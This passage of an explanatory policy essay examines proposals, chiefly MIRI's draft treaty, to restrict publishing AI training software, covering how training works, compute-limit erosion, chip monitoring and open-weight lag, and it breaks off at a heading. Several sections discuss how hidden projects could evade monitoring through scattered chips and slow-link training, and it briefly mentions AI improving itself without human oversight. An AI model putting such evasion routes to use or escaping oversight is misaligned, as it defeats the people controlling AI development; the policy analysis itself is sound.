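# Restricting the publication of AI training software, and how far such limits reach into ordinary software

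## What AI training software is and what it means to publish it

AI training software consists of the programs people use to produce an AI model or to train an existing one further. It ranges from scripts of a couple of hundred lines to systems that run one calculation on thousands of chips for months. Much of it is public. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write their training programs, is free to download, and so are many of the programs that companies and universities have built on it.

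Some proposals for slowing or stopping the development of dangerous AI would limit the publication of this software, alongside controls on chips and finished models. Could such a limit apply only to training software, or would it also have to cover the compilers, numerical libraries, programming languages and coding agents (AI systems that write and run software from instructions) that people use to build it? If it does extend to those tools, can legal definitions and exemptions limit its scope without making it easy to evade?

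### How training works

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The whole procedure fits in *microgpt*, a 200-line file that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released in February 2026. It needs only the programming language Python to run. The script trains a tiny model on about 32,000 first names, and the trained model produces new ones, such as "karia" and "vialan".

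The script begins by turning text into numbers. Each letter of the alphabet gets an integer, and one extra symbol marks where a name starts and ends, which makes 27 symbols, or tokens. Next it fills the model's 4,192 weights with small random values. Then it repeats the same few steps a thousand times. It takes one name and, at each position, computes the probability that the model gives to every token that could come next. It compares those probabilities with the letter that really does come next and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss:

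loss = −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave the correct token, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. If it gives all 27 tokens the same probability, the loss is −log(1/27), or about 3.3, which is roughly where the script starts.

To lower the loss, the script has to know which way to move each weight. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight goes up a little. Karpathy's toy example is L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient for a is b + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. A model is a much longer chain of such sums, and the software finds all the gradients in one pass by starting at the loss and working backwards, multiplying the rates of change along the way (backpropagation). It then adjusts every weight. In its simplest form the rule is:

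new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Microgpt uses a refinement called Adam, which also keeps running averages of earlier gradients. After a thousand rounds, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss falls to about 2.37. That corresponds to a probability of about 9% for the right letter, up from under 4%, which is still low but enough for the output to sound like names.

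Karpathy describes how a commercial model differs, and none of the differences alters this loop. The training text contains trillions of tokens, each step processes millions of them, and training runs on thousands of GPUs (graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel) for months. The result is a program that continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations, then on scored examples of its own answers.

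Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, uses the same loop and skips only the opening step of setting the weights to random numbers, as Howard (2024) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI*. Howard's example is a version of Qwen 2, a Chinese model, that other developers fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. The original model described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China, and the altered model described it as a sovereign state whose status is in dispute. A rule on training software therefore affects people who alter models as well as people who build them from scratch, unless its drafters separate the two.

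### From the script down to the operating system

Nearly all the software in a large training run is there for efficiency. Karpathy writes of microgpt that "everything else is just efficiency", but efficiency determines what anyone can afford to train. His earlier and larger project, nanochat, gives some idea of what efficient software makes possible. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, put it at around 8,000 lines, mostly Python on top of PyTorch. It trains a model of about 561 million weights in four hours on eight rented GPUs, for about $100.

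At the far end is a run whose engineers have described it in unusual detail. Apertus is a family of language models from ETH Zurich, its sister institute EPFL in Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The largest has 70 billion weights, nearly 17 million times as many as microgpt. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report training it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, tell the same story from the machine room, where the big model took more than 6 million GPU-hours over roughly three months. The software under it looked like this:

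| Layer | In the Apertus run | What it does | Use outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script | The team's own launch scripts | Sets batch size, learning rate, when to save and stop | None |
| Library for splitting the work | Megatron-LM, from Nvidia | Divides one model and its data among many chips | Almost none |
| Training framework | PyTorch | Does arithmetic on large arrays and finds gradients | Some |
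| Communication library | NCCL, from Nvidia | Combines results from different chips | Some |
| Chip-level code | CUDA, from Nvidia | Runs calculations on the GPU | Wide |
| Compiler | libnvrtc, from Nvidia | Translates CUDA code into chip instructions as the job runs | Wide |
| Programming language | Python | Expresses the upper layers | Very wide |
| Operating system | Linux | Manages memory, files and devices | Very wide |
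| Network and storage | libfabric, Lustre | Move data between machines and disks | Wide |

Most of the code the Apertus team wrote was in the top layer. These scripts set how to divide the model, how quickly to change the learning rate, and how to save everything shortly before a time slot on the shared machine ran out. In the layer below, the team took Megatron-LM and changed the loss, the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and the activation function (a small formula that the network applies to its numbers between rounds of multiplication). The team's activation function, xIELU, was new, and in some versions of the software its Python implementation broke PyTorch's compiling feature, so the job would not run. CSCS engineers wrote a replacement in CUDA and tuned it to run about 20% faster. The chip-level code in this run therefore included both CUDA, a platform that any physicist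 might use, and a few lines that make sense only inside a neural network.

Lower in the software stack, the engineers fixed software that was not written for language models. The compiler library sometimes crashed at start-up. The crash was hard to reproduce in small tests but almost certain at full scale, until the team packaged a newer version. A timing bug in the Linux kernel crashed machines during long runs. Kernel developers had fixed it in 2022, but the latest kernel the centre had validated for its system lacked the fix, so the engineers put their own copy of it into Nvidia's driver. They also traced slow communication to libfabric, a general networking library, which was sending some control messages in the wrong traffic class. Anyone who installs libfabric 2.2 or later gets that fix, whatever they use the library for.

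The Alps supercomputer hosts separate platforms for climate and weather work and for conventional scientific simulation, over the same network. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, gives Linux and Python as standard examples of open-source software going back to the early internet. On this evidence, the layers that exist only for AI are the scripts and the library that splits up the model, plus a few lines added to lower layers. PyTorch and NCCL are harder to classify because their developers had deep learning in mind, but fast array arithmetic and automatic gradients are useful to anyone who fits an equation to data.

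### Ideas, code, weights and know-how

The xIELU episode also involved four separate things that a restriction could target. The idea is a formula that two researchers published in a paper, and any competent programmer who reads the paper can write a version of it. The source code is a particular written version, such as the Python implementation or the faster CUDA one. The weights are what the code produces when it runs on the data. For the 70-billion-weight Apertus model, they fill about 132 gigabytes, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on the models' second generation. Know-how is whatever knowledge let the CSCS engineers work out why the formula failed.

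Training code and model weights are often published separately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes with public recipes for 48 training runs whose weights are not public, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again. Publishing weights without the training code is much more common. Xu and colleagues write that even the strongest openly released models typically come without the data, code and recipes used to make them. Running a model does require some code, but that code is short (Howard counted under 300 lines for Meta's Llama 3) and contains no training loop.

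Know-how is the hardest of the four to copy, and much of it is about running large jobs. During the reinforcement-learning stage of Apertus, two programs on the same machine would occasionally crash because they had picked the same network port at random. Coles and colleagues put the chance of this at about 0.6% in a small job and about 78% on 256 machines. A reader of the code would have had little reason to suspect the problem. Some know-how does get written down. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) reconstructs Karpathy's reasoning from the revision history published with the file. But experience still helps. When two faults much like those of the first Apertus campaign appeared in the next one, the earlier diagnostic work shortened the repair, and the centre has since documented one of the fixes publicly.

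### Writing, using, publishing and exporting

Publishing training software means putting a copy where the public can get it. A person can write the software and never run it, and a company can use it for years, and sell access to the resulting models, without showing anyone the code. Exporting the software means sending it to another country or to a foreign person, which can happen in private. A researcher who emails an unpublished script to a colleague abroad has exported it without publishing it. A file on a public website can be reached from nearly every country, and how export law treats that case depends on the country.

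Legislators have not always kept these acts apart. Howard complained that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, used the words "release" and "deploy" without defining either. Howard offered workable definitions, in which releasing a model means giving its weights and code to someone else, free or for money, and deploying it means running a system that uses them, inside or outside the company. Howard wanted the law to regulate only deployment, because files do no harm until somebody runs them. Howard also observed that there is no technical way to limit released weights and code to a chosen group, since both are ordinary files that anyone can copy. People who favour limits on release can use the same fact to support their case.

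Publication can be more or less open. To get the Apertus weights, users must accept a usage policy through a form. The training code is in public repositories under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

For ordinary software, "open source" means a licence of that sort, but for AI the term is in dispute. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software. Under this definition, people may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. Its developers must publish the code that trains and runs it. They need not publish all the training data, only sufficiently detailed information about it, a rule that critics think is too lenient. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can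 download, whatever else its developers hold back. Meta's Llama 2 is open-weight, but the Open Source Initiative does not recognise it as open source. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model and a description of its training methods, but no training data.

### Who publishes training software

Companies publish much of the software used to train AI models. Nvidia publishes Megatron-LM, and Meta publishes Lingua, a training library that the *Physics of Language Models* runs use in modified form. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in chips, has an interest in software that trains models well on its own hardware. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with training code, data mixtures and saved weights from every major stage of a model trained entirely on AMD GPUs. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, started verl, a widely used library for reinforcement learning.

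PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation with many corporate members. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases models with their code and data. Governments also pay for some of the work. Smith and colleagues note that the French state has funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a Python library with more than 3.5 billion downloads that is used to train smaller and older kinds of model.

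Universities also publish code, which tends to come from a mixture of sources. Xu and colleagues list 14 repositories for the second Apertus release, including Swiss versions of Nvidia's Megatron-LM and ByteDance's verl. Individuals publish too. Goldman (2025), in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*, reported that Karpathy released nanochat for an AI education start-up, presenting it as something that anyone with one GPU server and about $100 could run.

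## The case for restricting training software

Supporters of limiting the publication of training software believe that some AI development has to stop, or at least slow down. They argue that limits on chips and on the size of training runs cannot hold it back for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and published papers and code spread those improvements to everyone else. On this view, governments that want the limits to last would have to restrict publication as well.

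Proposals to restrict AI development have widened over time. A 2023 treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have banned the development of AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computation. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, in a report commissioned by the US State Department, recommended a legal ceiling on training computation and urged officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published the fullest proposal, which would also restrict research on training methods and the sharing of its results. No country has adopted MIRI's proposal.

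### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They want to prevent superintelligence, by which they mean AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until someone knows how to build it safely. Their limits on training use FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps in a run:

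| Size of run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| From 10^22 FLOP up to those ceilings | The developer reports the run in advance with its code and data, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

Developers already exceed these ceilings. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, puts the training of the largest Apertus model at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025. Many of those have public weights, so the draft lets people use them and forbids only heavy retraining. Nanochat, the $100 project, needs roughly a hundredth of the computation at which monitoring would begin.

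A separate rule would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running at realistic speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. People with unmonitored chips could therefore train little more than small models.

Article VIII deals with research, and it exists in two versions. The one in the November 2025 report lists four classes of restricted research:

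- training methods that would greatly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or greatly cut the computation it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or for evading the FLOP limits
- advances in making AI chips
- the design of better AI chips

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version with five classes, in its *Article VIII*. The extra class is research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, which the report covers in its opening paragraph instead. The two differ more on methods. The website's version covers any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capability or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". That would include a change that made training 5% cheaper, which the report's version probably would not, since it requires a "significant" gain in capability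 or a "dramatic" saving. The website's version also covers training methods optimised for consumer hardware, even if they are not new.

In both versions an international body sorts restricted research into Controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and Banned research, which countries would have to prevent. Countries also could not help anyone with Banned research by funding or hosting it, or by "teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips". This clause has no minimum size, so publishing a 200-line script that runs on a laptop would break it if the script contained a banned method.

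Neither version of Article VIII names a training framework, a compiler or a programming language. The report defines 20 terms, but not "controlled tools". Its definition of the methods behind frontier models includes optimizers and parallelism strategies, which make up a library like Megatron-LM. In practice, the boundary would therefore depend on the Research Controls division of the treaty's Coalition Technical Body, which would interpret the categories and could redraw them. The United States and China could each veto a change. In an emergency, the body's director could change the boundary immediately for up to 30 days. The report expressly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities.

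The report's Article IV adds a list of permitted methods, the AI Technique Whitelist. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on the list, and inspectors would read the training code to check compliance. A new method could not be used at that scale until the Coalition Technical Body approved it, even if nobody had banned research on it.

### Whether AI development has to slow

Scher and colleagues at MIRI begin with the risk of extinction. Nobody can read a finished model's goals from its weights or set them by hand. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to solve this problem before they build AI that is better than people at every mental task. They add that a 10% chance of extinction would be far above the risks that regulators accept elsewhere. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of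 an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. The survey is good evidence that many researchers are worried, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

A serious objection is that governments could abuse the powers that a halt requires. Officials would track chips, inspect training runs and interview researchers. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* would also have them monitor the "whereabouts" of people who used to work on restricted topics, though the report's version omits that word. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but reply that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This reply is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon, because the surveillance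 would bring very little benefit if superintelligence were 50 years away or never arrived.

Another objection is that governments could wait to pause until the danger is clear. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which is more intrusive.

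A weaker form of the claim now has support inside AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Responding for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI must not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight. Neither asked for the decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind.

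The case for restricting training software depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Over a two-year pause it would fall ninefold, which a regulator could allow for by setting a low ceiling on computation. Over 20 years it would fall about 3.5 billion-fold, if the trend could continue that long. Someone who wants a short pause can therefore share every worry about AI and still see no need to restrict research.

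### How fast a computation limit wears out

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, on which MIRI relies. If the computation needed falls by a factor r each year, a hundredfold fall takes

years = ln 100 / ln r

and with r = 3 that is 4.6 / 1.1, or about 4.2 years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take 10^22, which is a week's work for 16 unmonitored H100s. The sum also works in the other direction. After 4.2 years, a legal run at the 10^24 ceiling would produce what a run of 10^26 FLOP produces with today's methods. By the count in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, only about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025.

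The same trend erodes the chip limit. The last column of the table below gives the time until one H100 can do what 16 do now.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 16 H100s to one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 times | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI. If better software keeps cutting the computation needed for training threefold a year, an ordinary PC could handle training that now takes a 16-chip cluster in roughly three and a half to four and a half years from now. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues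 worry most about such jumps because they might come with little warning.

The threefold figure may no longer be right. OpenAI's November post included the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the loss that Karpathy's script minimises, averaged over a fixed body of text, here OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. An improvement of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the earlier rate and about eight months at the later one.

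These numbers cannot simply replace the threefold figure, because loss falls when developers use more computation as well as when they use better methods. OpenAI attributed the 2026 speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research together with larger runs. If that is right, the steep slope partly reflects delayed gains. However, a METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by the commentator Zvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought that gains in compute efficiency were a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, but gave no figure.

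A public contest measures software progress more cleanly, though at a tiny scale. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips in the shortest time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. That is a 33-fold speedup in about two years, or five- to sixfold a year. Some of the speedup comes from code that uses the chips better, and techniques that help a tiny model may not help a large one.

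Developers have also found gains outside pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, as reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. MIRI's draft partly accounts for this by counting later stages of training towards its FLOP limits.

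Ho's estimate also predates AI systems that do much AI research themselves. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR examined Anthropic in late 2026 and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as in the period to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The speedup was probably mostly due to AI's own contribution. The recent evidence suggests that threefold is now on the low side, but only the speedrun measures something close to the computation needed for a fixed result, and it uses a toy model.

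### Whether control of chips would be enough

People who accept this arithmetic can still reject limits on research. Miotti and Wasil's cap restricts computation, as does the global "pause button" that Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025. Hardware is much easier to control than software because a few companies dominate its supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs. MIRI agrees that software is much harder to monitor, so it would control AI mainly through hardware. If methods improve, a regulator can lower the thresholds, and the draft already gives its technical body that power.

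Chip control would also slow research on methods. Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Scher also cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. If researchers need large computers to learn whether a method works, a government that controls those computers also controls much of the research on methods. In that case, the threefold trend would not continue at the same pace, since it comes from years when computing was unrestricted.

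MIRI answers that much research takes little computing power. Its researcher Peter Barnett found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. Lower thresholds would help for a time, but within a few years a regulator would have to monitor gaming PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

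Both sets of findings can be true if researchers can develop candidate methods on small machines but need large ones to learn which are worth using. Chip control would then slow progress considerably without stopping it. That might be enough for a pause of a few years but would probably fail over decades.

A limit on capability would avoid some of the difficulty. Under Pachocki's proposal, a better method brings a developer closer to the limit just as extra chips do. Both lower the loss, so nobody would need to ban the method. But loss does not capture gains from reasoning, and Pachocki acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Such a limit would bind only developers who measure and report their loss, and MIRI's main fear is a hidden project that does neither.

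### Training on scattered chips

Chip control works because large training runs have needed thousands of chips in one place, joined by fast links. MIRI's draft therefore applies its 16-chip limit to chips that share a building, have fast connections or work together over a network, and lets inspectors slow the links inside a monitored data centre. With 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow links could keep serving an existing chatbot but could not train a new one.

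Software that trains models efficiently over slow links would undermine both measures, because a developer could divide a run among many small sites that would not stand out. A site with sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such sites would need a week if slow communication caused no loss of efficiency. Real systems lose a lot of efficiency, but better methods reduce the loss. This is why MIRI would restrict distributed training methods even when they do not produce better models.

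One objection is that the draft already outlaws the network itself, since it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But that ban is of little use if inspectors cannot find the network, and ordinary internet traffic between small sites is much harder to spot than a building that draws as much power as a town. Another objection is that universities and small companies, which cannot afford a large cluster, have good reasons to pool their machines. This objection has no similar answer. Under the draft, these institutions would lose a cheap way to train models because other people could use it to hide their training.

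### From methods to publication

Published code spreads improvements. Chinese developers used Muon, an optimizer from the NanoGPT contest, to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, according to 4o4 AI, a website that summarised METR's analysis of the contest. Like the Apertus team, they needed nobody's permission to build on published work.

A sceptic can reply that the leading companies already keep their best methods secret, and that other developers can rebuild a method from the idea alone. Scher largely agrees, because algorithmic secrets are small and hard to secure, and expects secrecy to delay hidden projects at the start but not to give lasting assurance. Evidence on how quickly developers copy one another could show how long the delay would last.

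MIRI's case for a ban rests on discouraging research as well as keeping it secret. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, and that most of them want a legal career. If the work became a crime punishable by prison, Scher guesses, speculatively, that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with publication and funding. A ban on publication would remove much of the reward for doing the research, even if some ideas still leaked.

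The list of permitted methods may make publication limits unnecessary. If inspectors read the code of every run above 10^22 FLOP and reject unfamiliar techniques, a new method cannot be used on monitored chips, whether or not its inventor publishes it. Publication limits would then make a difference only for people who train on hidden chips or below the monitoring threshold. This group includes the secret projects that MIRI fears most, along with nearly every student and hobbyist. The case for limiting publication therefore depends heavily on how many chips would escape monitoring, and nobody knows that number.

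Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope that harm outside AI would be negligible. That harm depends on how far the rules extend into general-purpose tools. Scher also warns that governments could use the enforcement measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The 2026 paper lists 28 such measures, including automated review of all production and research code at high-risk organisations and official review of results before publication. An agreement might even limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data to make the model less able to do AI research. Scher writes that computer scientists, who often work in public code repositories, would have to change this practice for high-risk work.

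## How much withholding training software slows other developers

The length of the early delay that Scher expects from secrecy depends on who is waiting and on what else they lack.

### What counts as delay

A developer can begin training once it has both chips and software, so whichever comes later sets the date:

start = max(time to get chips, time to get software)

The delay from withholding training software is how much later a developer can start training than if the software had been published. If a company must wait 12 months for chips and could write its own software in six, withholding doesn't delay it. If a company already has chips, could install a published library in one month and would need six to write its own, withholding delays it by five months. The delay depends on the developer's quickest way to get the software, which could be writing it, hiring someone who has built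 it before, stealing it, or waiting for another organisation to publish something similar.

Hobbyists depend almost entirely on published code. Few of them could write a replacement for PyTorch, and many would never start without it. They also have very few chips, so they would mostly lose the ability to train small models. They cannot even run a leading model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended set-up for running it has 64 or more AI processors.

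A start-up denied training software can hire engineers and rent chips to build its own, so it loses months and salaries. A state can pay for a large team and can also use spies to get the software, so the delay may be short if it has chips. Better software hardly helps a state without them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, and most governments are waiting for chips.

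A limit on publication therefore hinders the people least able to train a dangerous model more than anyone else. Supporters of such limits can answer that small developers still matter because others adopt their inventions, as Chinese companies did with the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT contest.

Computation is a better measure than time of how much withholding a single method slows a developer. A developer who lacks a technique that halves the computing a run needs can still do the run by paying for twice as much. At the threefold yearly trend that MIRI relies on, a halving equals ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63 years of average progress. Losing one such method might hardly affect a state with spare chips, but it would noticeably raise costs for a start-up that rents its chips by the hour.

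### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known attempt to withhold a language model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and wrote more coherent text than its predecessors. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others online. Much of the method was still public. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a 2018 model whose design was public, and the paper explained that OpenAI had chosen its training text by collecting web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and rated well.

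OpenAI released two intermediate sizes of the model in May and August and the full weights in November, just under nine months after the announcement. On 22 August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released a model as large as the full version. They had no earlier experience of language modelling, and trained it on their own reconstruction of the data with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing that Google gave them free.

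The missing code probably delayed Gokaslan and Cohen by less than six months. They started from the published code of Grover, a model of similar size from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. Many of Grover's settings carried over. Even with OpenAI's own code, they would still have had to collect the text, find the computing power and wait for the run to finish. Having GPT-2's weights would have saved them the whole effort.

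Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a replica of OpenAI's GPT-2 in June 2019. After talking to OpenAI, he decided not to release it, and he then found that it was weaker than the original. His experience suggests that a lack of know-how slowed developers more than a lack of access to code did.

Other organisations were also publishing large-scale training software. In August 2019 Nvidia announced a model of the GPT-2 type with 8.3 billion weights and released the code behind it, the first version of the Megatron-LM library that the Apertus team used six years later. Only OpenAI was withholding its work, and a legal limit that applied to everyone would also have covered Grover and Megatron-LM, leaving the students less to build on. The GPT-2 case is therefore good evidence that one company's withholding causes little delay while its peers keep publishing, but weak evidence about a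 general ban. GPT-2 was also a larger version of a known design, and an unfamiliar method might take longer to work out.

Rebuilding has since become much cheaper. In 2024 Karpathy trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672, roughly a 75th of what the students spent. The saving came from both better chips and better software.

### How far open-weight models trail

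The closest thing to a current measurement is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. CAISI (2026), the group at the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

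p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and converts ability to a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were more than ten times higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

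The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate differs mainly because it used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or by accident, so CAISI's estimate is more reliable.

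Others have made estimates too. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers work by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). HeadTopics' Japanese article *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the December 2026 figures of Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models.

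| Who estimated | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five fields, some of them private | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models against earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task a model can finish half the time | About 4.4 months |
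| Raschka, in HeadTopics | One public index, held fixed over time | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

Raschka's figures for individual models vary widely. On the day its weights came out, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. The lag also depends on the skill being measured. In a joint test of hacking ability by CAISI and UK AISI in July 2026, leading American models averaged 76.2% on a benchmark built from flaws in the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

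The time between a company's release and its fastest follower's is the most that secrecy after the release can have delayed that follower. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and gave only a bare outline of how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). If OpenAI had published its method on the day of the announcement, DeepSeek could have saved at most about four months. It could have saved more if OpenAI had published as soon as it had the method.

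The delay caused by secrecy could be anywhere below that ceiling, because other factors also affect the lag. Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips, which widens it. They can narrow it by training on the answers of American models, called distillation, which requires no access to anyone's training code. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports complaints that they do this. Comparisons of publicly released models also understate the distance to what a leading company has in-house, because companies hold stronger models than the ones they sell, a point Zvi quotes from the forecaster Peter Wildeford.

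The lag also doesn't measure the effect of a law restricting the publication of training software. Open-weight releases seldom come with training code, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* also notes, so the lag compares two groups of developers who generally keep their own training code private and build on the same public tools. Nobody has observed how far the followers would trail if they also lacked access to PyTorch, Megatron-LM and the research literature, but the lag would probably be longer, perhaps much longer.

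A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean that followers are closer. If other leading developers have sped up as much as Anthropic, a follower five months behind them now trails by as much progress as one ten months behind did before.

### What Chinese developers have published

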